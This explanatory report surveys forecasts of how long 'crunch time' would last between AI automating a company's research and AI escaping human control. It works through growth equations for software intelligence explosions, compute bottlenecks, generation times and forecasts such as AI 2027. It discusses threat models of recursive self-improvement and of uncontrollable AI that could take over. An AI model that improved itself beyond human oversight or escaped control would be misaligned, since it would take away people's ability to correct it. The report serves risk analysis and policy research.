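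A single figure for how much AI speeds up research can mislead. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared Anthropic's public report from August with what it had written privately. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, four months before the company announced it, although most of the researchers closest to the data at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

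Outsiders know more about Anthropic than about its rivals. For Google, they have remarks such as Logan Kilpatrick's in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes without any data. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting laws either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard indicators to officials and independent auditors. Without such a requirement, a company other than Anthropic could be the first to automate its research, and the public might have no figures that showed it.

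### What each definition implies

On the available evidence, no company had reached the full or almost full automation of research that starts Cotra's crunch time. Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous in August and said in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all its research staff. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The index and the interviews leave it somewhat unclear how much "almost fully" requires, but 26% is well short of any ordinary reading of the phrase.

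The start could still be close. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation is fragile because it rests on a few months of data, and the remaining tasks may be those that need the most judgement. Earlier in 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the same event would more likely than not come after 2028.

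Some people who say that crunch time has begun use a looser start marker than Cotra's. Nathan Labenz, the Cognitive Revolution host who said in spring 2026 that it had arguably arrived, described Cotra's window as opening when AI is powerful enough to accelerate AI research dramatically, which can happen well before AI replaces the researchers. He also cited her admission on 5 March that AI was already starting to meet the predictions she had made in January. After METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. By Labenz's marker, crunch time had probably begun at one company by October, though it had not begun by Cotra's own marker.

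Hadshar's criterion is whether important decisions are bunching together, and there were many in the autumn of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and proposed five elements for a law on advanced AI, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also welcomed a White House accord on outside evaluators and an incident hotline with China. His company had postponed its next large training run and adopted a short waiting period before using new models in research.

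The weight these decisions deserve is disputed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the warnings as the same ones its author has heard since 2019, now repeated for the benefit of a company that had just listed its shares. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the delayed training run. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the company's restraint, but this does not show that a law would be unimportant. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion because ordinary policymaking could not keep up with one. If they are right, late 2026 could well fall within the lawmakers' crunch time, even if the engineers' is still to come. Nobody can yet compare late 2026 with 2027 or 2028.

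Under the definition based on safety work, whether the period had begun by late November 2026 depends on how fast that work grows and when superintelligence arrives. If safety work doubles every year, the period lasts about a year, so it had begun only if superintelligence arrives by about the end of 2027. In Todd's extrapolation, AI is only just approaching full automation of Anthropic's research by then. If safety work grows by 10% a year, the period lasts seven years, and anyone who expects superintelligence before late 2033 would conclude that it had already begun.

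Growth of 10% a year seems too slow if companies use their AI for safety research as they say they will, but the figures needed to determine the growth rate are missing. Anthropic measured how it split its computing power between capability and safety research during one week in July but warned that the split is a poor guide to effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model.

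## How a growth model gives a length in months

By Ajeya Cotra's definition, crunch time begins when AI takes over all the research at a leading company. How long people would then have depends largely on how quickly the AI improves its successors. Nobody has seen this happen, so researchers estimate it with an equation that economists wrote for the growth of whole economies. Using a simple version, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. Modest changes to their inputs change that to anywhere from under a year to more than twenty years.

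### The equation

Chan and colleagues write the growth of AI software as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If a new method lets the company train an equally good model with half the computing power, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. E is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI.

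The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they improve it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for one another.

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every month, however good the software already is. Adding 10 is a 10% gain when A is 100 but only a 1% gain when A is 1,000, so the company has to keep adding researchers to keep A growing at the same percentage rate.

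While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs lets the company run twice as many on the same chips. Replacing E with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the extra AI labour more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, and progress speeds up. When r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady percentage rate. When r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits.

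The link between A and E is exact only if A measures how cheaply a company can run its AI. If a company instead uses better software to train a more capable model, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability. They call this assumption "potentially questionable".

### From the equation to 17 months

To put numbers into the equation, Chan and colleagues averaged earlier estimates for three fields of AI, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

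The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to halve the computing power needed to train an AI model. The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total. By then the software is 512 times as good and is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

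Chan and colleagues stopped at nine doublings because that is enough for a tenfold acceleration, but crunch time wouldn't necessarily end there. Nobody knows how many doublings separate full automation from AI that people can't control, so the table gives the total time in months for three possible numbers of doublings. In every row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| λ − β | 5 doublings | 9 doublings | 20 doublings |
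|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| 0 | 22.5 | 40.5 | 90 |
| −0.2 | 30 | 75 | 454 |

The number of doublings matters a great deal if λ is equal to β or smaller, but hardly matters if λ is well above β, because the later doublings then take only days. In the second row, going from nine doublings to twenty adds less than two months. There is probably room for many doublings. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, which is about 20 to 53 doublings.

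The starting pace matters just as much. If the switch to AI researchers immediately made progress five times as fast, every figure in the table would shrink to a fifth, and the 17 months would become about three and a half. The 17-month calculation includes no such jump. Progress may also have sped up already. If the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic applied to software efficiency, and the 4.5 months did not yet reflect it, nine doublings would take eight to nine months.

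The equation doesn't determine how big the jump would be. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divided the amount of text its models could generate in a day by the amount a model generates on a task that takes a person eight hours. If a company went from 5,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones, and λ were 1.40, progress would become more than 100,000 times as fast and the first doubling would take less than two minutes. No training run or experiment could finish in that time, so something outside the equation has to limit the jump.

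### How good the estimates of r are

The estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour, and compared growth in the number of papers with the rate at which each field's algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimate of r is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71.

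Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade. An earlier estimate for computer chess, where researchers have a much better record of how programs improved, was 0.83.

There are several reasons to think the estimates are too high or too low:

- Companies were using rapidly growing amounts of computing power over the same years, and some methods pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones with little. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may therefore be due to chips, which would make r too high.
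- Fields borrow from one another. Language models use a technique called residual connections that owes a lot to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research Ho and Whitfill counted, r is too low.
- Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better use of tools. This would also make r too low.
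- A better researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. If so, gains in capability add more research labour than the equation allows for, and r is again too low.

Ho and Whitfill call some of the individual exponents unrealistic. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although extra researchers usually get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill hope the ratio of λ to β is about right even if the individual values are not.

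A reliable estimate of r may be enough to tell whether progress would accelerate, but it would leave the length uncertain, because the 17 months depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If both exponents were half as large, r would stay at about 1.39, but the difference would drop to about 0.2. Nine doublings would then take 25 months, and progress would not be ten times as fast until about month 32.

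### Computing power for experiments

Chan and colleagues leave computing power and data out of their equation for simplicity, although experiments need chips.

Ho and Whitfill use a second method to show how much this could matter. It combines OpenAI's staff and computing power into one measure of research input. Each year from late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. Based on OpenAI's budget, Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. These numbers imply an r just below 1.

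A software-only explosion assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed, so AI can multiply only the labour, which is the other third. Under a standard formula for combining the two, this cuts r to a third of its value, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, cutting λ from 1.40 to 0.47 turns 17 months into more than 23 years. Companies would buy more chips in the meantime, so this isn't a realistic forecast. The calculation still implies that software alone would not produce an explosion, and that the pace would depend on how fast the supply of chips grew.

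The standard formula assumes that labour can partly replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch between the two when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, one can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits total output.

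As chips became cheaper compared with salaries, the companies used far more computing power per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. On this measure, plentiful AI labour could make up for a fixed stock of chips.

However, the companies were also training much larger models, and a test on a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, this time counting how many experiments a company could run at close to full scale. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and they estimated an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments does not speed up research.

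The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong because of it.

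More efficient algorithms would not remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and for full-scale training by the same proportion. Researchers would have to get better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small scales. Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers, although only a few companies could afford to repeat such tests at full scale.

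Even a real bottleneck could leave room for a large acceleration. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That figure applies when labour and computing power matter equally at the start. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the limit is less than eight times.

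A ceiling like this would barely change the 17 months, because progress would reach it late. If progress could never go more than five times as fast as today, nine doublings would take about 18 months. With a ceiling of three times today's speed, they would take about 20. The ceiling would matter much more if progress jumped suddenly when automation arrives, and so would affect the chance that crunch time lasts only weeks.

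### Hard tasks and research in sequence

The equation starts from the point where AI does all the research, so it leaves out the delay that people's remaining tasks caused in the 100-day example. Cunningham and colleagues point out that extra chips for running AI help less and less if the human labour alongside them doesn't grow.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. The simulation lets a richer economy pay for more research, so it models more than a company with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

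The equation also fails to account for research that has to happen in order. It gives infinite progress for infinite labour, even over five minutes. Economists had tested it on economies in which research grew by a few per cent a year, whereas automation might multiply research labour a thousandfold.

Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of the software limits how much researchers can add to it at once, however many there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the usual model, researchers can tell from historical data whether r is above 1 by checking whether software has improved faster than research input has grown. With a limit on parallel work, they also need to know another number, which Ho and Whitfill say makes the alternative harder to estimate.

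### Generation time

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, with each gain feeding back into research immediately. In practice, AI improves in steps, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

When r is above 1, the continuous equation gives infinite quality at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, it comes after about 19 months. Ord proves that if progress happens in steps, a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the improvements to add up without limit. If each system were the square of its predecessor but always took three months to build, quality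 would grow very fast but never become infinite.

Ord illustrates shrinking generations with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AIs that do research improve the chips they run on. As in Christiano's example, each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord, like almost everyone else, doesn't think real progress would go to infinity. The length of crunch time depends largely on how short a generation can get. The loops he lists take anywhere from decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, to seconds, for changes to the software that gives a model its tools. The quick loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the model itself also changes.

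He finds it plausible that growth during an explosion would accelerate while generations got shorter, then hold steady at a very fast rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

If each generation takes three months, only four fit in a year. To estimate how this affects the length, we can use Chan and colleagues' values for λ, β and the starting pace, but assume that better software adds to the AI workforce only when a new generation arrives. Ideas still get harder to find between generations.

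| Time between generations | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| None (continuous improvement) | 15 months |
| 1 month | 20 months |
| 3 months | 27 months |
| 6 months | 36 months |

(The continuous case takes 15 months instead of 17 because Chan and colleagues hold the pace constant within each doubling.)

Waiting three months for each generation adds a year and makes each improvement larger than the last. The first new generation has software about 1.5 times as good as the one before, and the ninth has software about five times as good as the eighth. People would have nine chances to test a new system before it took over the research, but the last few systems would differ greatly from anything they had tested. Ord gives large jumps between models as one reason self-improving AI would be dangerous, since society could not learn from the systems in between.

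The table may overstate the delay. A company can use some improvements immediately, such as a more efficient way to run its existing model, and it can keep improving a model after the main training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter.

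However, a company that halves the computing power a training run needs can finish in half the time or train a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, from which outsiders could learn more about the length of crunch time than from a general statement that research is speeding up.

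### Whether the model measures the right thing

Chan and colleagues' equation represents all software improvements with a single number, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this is implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

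Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, and research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. Each has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates.

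To estimate r for efficiency, Tadepalli compares how fast AI gets cheaper at fixed tasks with how fast the companies' research staff grows. Efficiency and staff have each grown roughly 2.5 times a year, so r is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, and data on how long such tasks take people. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Software accounts for a little under half of the growth in horizons. This gives an r of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

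Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its r was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

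These results partly support Chan and colleagues' approach. If efficiency limits progress, their equation is right to focus on how many AI researchers a company can run. But they use data on how efficiently companies can train models, while the size of the workforce depends on how efficiently companies can run them. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07 and β still at 1.01, nine doublings take about 34 months, and a tenfold acceleration needs about 47 doublings. Tadepalli's estimate also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which could slow progress further.

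Efficiency is a poor guide to when crunch time ends. Ord says models of this kind show an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards them as something like a lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would probably change little.

A count of doublings therefore can't show when people would lose control. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, a company could go through all nine doublings in 17 months and end up with 512 times as many AIs, none more capable than those it started with. It could also train one much more capable system after the second doubling and lose control within eight months.

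## Published estimates of the length

Published estimates of the length of crunch time run from a few months to several decades, but few measure the same interval. Some forecasters start counting when AI can write all of a company's code, and others when it can do a fifth of the economy's tasks. Several stop counting at superintelligence, but Ajeya Cotra's definition ends crunch time at the loss of control, which may come much earlier.

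### Two early estimates

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, and superintelligence as the ability to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

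Müller and Bostrom asked about only those two horizons, so their survey can't show whether the typical expert expected five years or twenty-five. Their starting point is also hard to match to crunch time as Cotra defines it, because a machine could equal the typical worker in most professions before or after it equals the best AI researchers.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric report used a model instead of a survey. His interval starts when AI could do 20% of economic tasks and ends when it could do all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. His central estimate was that AI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute to do every task as to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, that increase would take four years. But useful AI would also attract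 investment and speed up research, and Davidson built the model to estimate how much sooner the interval would end as a result. As noted earlier, he put the chance that it lasts less than a year at about 15%, and less than five years at about 60%.

Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. His settings put full automation around 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth should make the interval shorter as well as earlier, because AI would cross the same 10,000-fold gap in less time. If the rest of the model is right, Davidson's 15% is now probably too low.

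### Turning compressed progress into a length of time

Forecasters often describe takeoff by how many years of progress would happen in one year. The length of crunch time is then the progress needed between its start and end markers, measured in years at the old pace, divided by the average speed-up.

Suppose it would take six years at the ordinary pace of progress to get from AI that can do all of a company's research to AI that people can't control. If progress averages six times that pace, the window as Cotra defines it lasts one year.

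The speed-up at the start of the window affects its length more than the much larger speed-ups that come later, because the slow early part takes up most of the time. Suppose the first three years' worth of progress comes at twice the old pace and the other three years' worth at ten times the old pace. The first half takes 18 months and the second takes less than four, so the window lasts about 22 months and the average speed-up is 3.3. Using the midpoint of 2 and 10 as the average would wrongly give a window of 12 months.

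### The AI 2027 forecast, stage by stage

The most detailed published estimate accompanied the AI 2027 scenario. *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, divides takeoff into three stages between four levels of AI.

The estimates start from a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all research tasks. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the company's median researcher. Superintelligence has the same lead at every cognitive task.

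For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people alone would need with a fixed stock of chips, and how much AI would speed them up at the beginning and end of the stage. They then ran simulations in which the speed-up rose gradually from one value to the other.

| Stage | Time for people alone (median) | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time (median) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
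| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months | 0 to 11 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months | 2 weeks to 56 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months | 4 days to over 100 years |

The last stage would need by far the most work but take the least time, because AI would be speeding people up about 600 times on average. People alone would need 95 years.

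The median estimate for the length of the whole takeoff is about a year. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. In the published scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months earlier than the forecasters' median. Cotra's starting point is closer to the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, which has a median date of July 2027, so her window to superintelligence would be about nine months.

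The speed-ups depend on a good deal of guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that coding alone might go about 100 times as fast with a superhuman coder, but that people would still choose the experiments and wait for chips to run them. So they listed the ways cheap coding could get more out of the same chips:

- The company could turn all its chips over to its most urgent project for a while (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
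- It could run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).

After a small deduction because copies of one AI share blind spots, the estimates combined to 5.8, and the forecasters settled on 5.

When they made a similar list for the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, which they thought was too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. The close agreement surprised them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. The main survey questions behind these two methods got only five, six and eight responses.

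Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the 19 years in the second stage by assuming that ten years of research at 2025 rates would produce AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that people would need five more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. Those five years would increase total research by half. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so total research would have to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to almost 34, an increase of about 19 years.

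If people needed ten more years in an earlier stage, instead of the guessed five, the total would have to double twice, from 20 years to 80, and this stage would take 60 years of human work. At the average speed-up the table implies for this stage, about 63 times, it would last eleven months instead of four.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also published longer estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Only three or four of its forecasters took part, and they expected the first stage to take about seven months and the second a year. Since December 2025, the forecast page has carried a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

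### Forethought's estimate of how much progress fits into a year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much AI progress could be compressed into a shorter time. Their simulation starts when AI has fully automated AI research and assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed. It uses a growth equation with three uncertain inputs: how much the first fully automated workforce speeds up software progress, the returns to research effort (r), and how much software can improve before reaching its limits. They sampled many combinations of these inputs and counted how often progress became very fast.

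They concluded that there was about a 60% chance that software improvements would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from chips and software together. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current progress comes from more training compute. If that is right, software would have to improve more than six times as fast as it does now to produce three years of total progress on its own in less than a year.

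This does not yet give the length of the window, because it has no end point. In the example where uncontrollable AI is six years of progress away, the window would last two years at a steady pace of three years' progress per year, and about seven months at a pace of ten. But the pace may not be steady. If software reached its limits after one year at the pace of three, and progress then returned to the old pace, the remaining three years' worth would take three more years, and the window would last four.

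The limits are the least certain of the three inputs. To estimate them, Davidson asked various people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and by how much, then had others review their guesses. In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed it was fair to say that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allowed. A wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely, because more simulated runs would have room to continue.

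### The AI Futures Project's later model

The AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 method in December 2025. The new model starts with the automated coder, which only has to replace a company's coding staff. That milestone is much easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so the window should be longer even if nothing else changes.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. His own forecast is 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure more, because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacture and the rest of the economy. Those take longer to improve than software, but a year might be enough for them to matter. He also thought that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer chips. Both adjustments are judgements,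 and the three-year one moves his median from more than three years to less.

To compare the two methods, the project also ran the new model from the old starting point, the superhuman coder. In that run, the probability of a takeoff as fast as the AI 2027 median was only 38%.

Most of the slowdown comes from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. The project calculated what would happen after full automation if AI's research taste kept improving while its chips and coding ability stayed fixed. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The project attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which it now bases on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various measures.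 More chips and better coding would make actual takeoff faster than this calculation suggests.

The uncertainty remains wide. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027. Strong acceleration is more common when the window opens early. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doubling times that shrink faster than the AI 2027 median. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an early start means a short window. He thinks a late start might also lead to one, because companies would have so many chips by then that the first capable AI could improve extremely fast.

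In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in April that faster progress in AI coding had moved the forecasts earlier. His median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the window between the two markers hardly changed. By August, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened slightly again, and that it was somewhat more confident in them because its evidence and model had improved.

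### Cotra's twelve months

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the default path might take 12 months from the start of an intelligence explosion to uncontrollable superintelligence that could easily take over the world. This is the figure that best fits her own definition of crunch time. She gave no calculation for it, and she also mentioned a two-year and a six-year window. She mentioned six months as the shortest window in which her plan for using AI labour would work, not as a forecast.

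Readers can check her 12-month estimate against their own beliefs about the pace of progress. Someone who accepts the estimate and thinks uncontrollable AI is ten years of ordinary progress beyond automated research must also believe that progress will average ten times its old pace. Someone who thinks a threefold speed-up is more realistic should expect that ten years of progress to take more than three years.

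She also thinks that once AI can do any remote job better than every human expert, it might take a year or two for such systems to control enough machinery to run chip factories, gather raw materials and make more of themselves. She expects this whether people or AI systems are in charge by then. This second feedback loop could restart growth even if software progress ran out.

### Long windows, and none

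Cotra finds that many people who want to speed AI up expect society to take 50 or 100 years to capture its benefits, and would like to cut that to 35. People who worry about AI may expect everything to happen in a few years or less, and want to stretch it to ten. Rob Wiblin remarked that the two sides may want roughly the same speed even though they campaign in opposite directions.

Besides the historical record, Cotra mentioned a more general reason to expect slow change. Projects usually take longer than planned, and any story about rapid progress will leave out obstacles that nobody has thought of. People who hold this view can doubt a one-year window without finding a mistake in the argument for it. Those who expect fast change reply that specific obstacles might keep growth below 1,000% a year but still let it rise well above 2%. Forecasts of peak economic growth differ more than a thousandfold,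 from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to thousands of per cent.

Surveys also point to a long interval, but the estimates are not firm. In the survey of AI researchers in the RAND report, the median date for full automation of labour is 69 years after the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. In a survey one year earlier, the gap was 104 years. Full automation of labour also requires businesses to deploy the machines, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish from the machines being capable of the work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect decades because they mostly count the time that businesses and institutions need to adapt.

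Others expect almost no crunch time. Cotra places *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, at the short end of the range. As she describes its view, someone discovers how to build extreme superintelligence at a hard-to-predict time, and AI goes rather suddenly from something like today's chatbots to a system vastly more intelligent than people. If that is right, there is no period in which AI could do a company's research while people could still control it.

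### The estimates side by side

| Forecaster | Opens | Closes | Method | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI matches typical workers in most professions | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | Expert survey | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Davidson (2023) | AI could do 20% of economic tasks | AI could do all of them | Growth model | 15% under 1 year, 60% under 5 |
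| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Work needed and speed-ups, simulated | Median about 1 year, 80% interval 3 months to over 70 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence | The same | 9 months between median dates |
| Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | Full automation of AI research | No end marker | Growth model, simulated | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 year |
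| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Model of coding and research taste, adjusted by judgement | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Progress ten times as fast | Growth equation | 17 months, from under 1 year to over 20 |
| Cotra, on 80,000 Hours | Start of the intelligence explosion | Uncontrollable AI | Judgement | About 1 year, perhaps 2 or 6 |
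| Cotra, on 80,000 Hours | AI beats every expert at remote work | AI and machines can make more of themselves | Judgement | 1 to 2 years |
| Survey in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform people at every task | Full automation of labour | Expert survey | 69 years between median dates |

Only Cotra's 12-month estimate ends with the loss of control. If control is lost before superintelligence, the estimates that end at superintelligence likely overstate how long people would have to act.

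### What the forecasters disagree about

The disagreement has three sources. Forecasters choose different markers, put different numbers into their models, and build the models differently.

The choice of start and end markers explains why some estimates are in decades and others in months. The longest intervals in the table end with businesses handing over nearly all human work. Someone could expect such an interval to last 60 years and still agree with Cotra that a single company might go from automated research to uncontrollable AI in one year. Markers matter less among forecasts about AI companies. Moving the start from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher only shortens the AI 2027 window from about thirteen months to nine. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains among people who use the same definitions and data, even if they have similar training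 and work in the same organisation.

Differences in inputs explain most of the gap between estimates of months and estimates of years. AI 2027 uses one model and one pair of markers, and varying the inputs alone gives an 80% interval of three months to more than 70 years. The most important input is whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes three months and each one takes 70% as long as the last, as in the AI 2027 model, ten doublings take just under ten months. If each takes 20% longer than the last, as in the later model's median case before it adds more chips and better coding, ten doublings take six and a half years.

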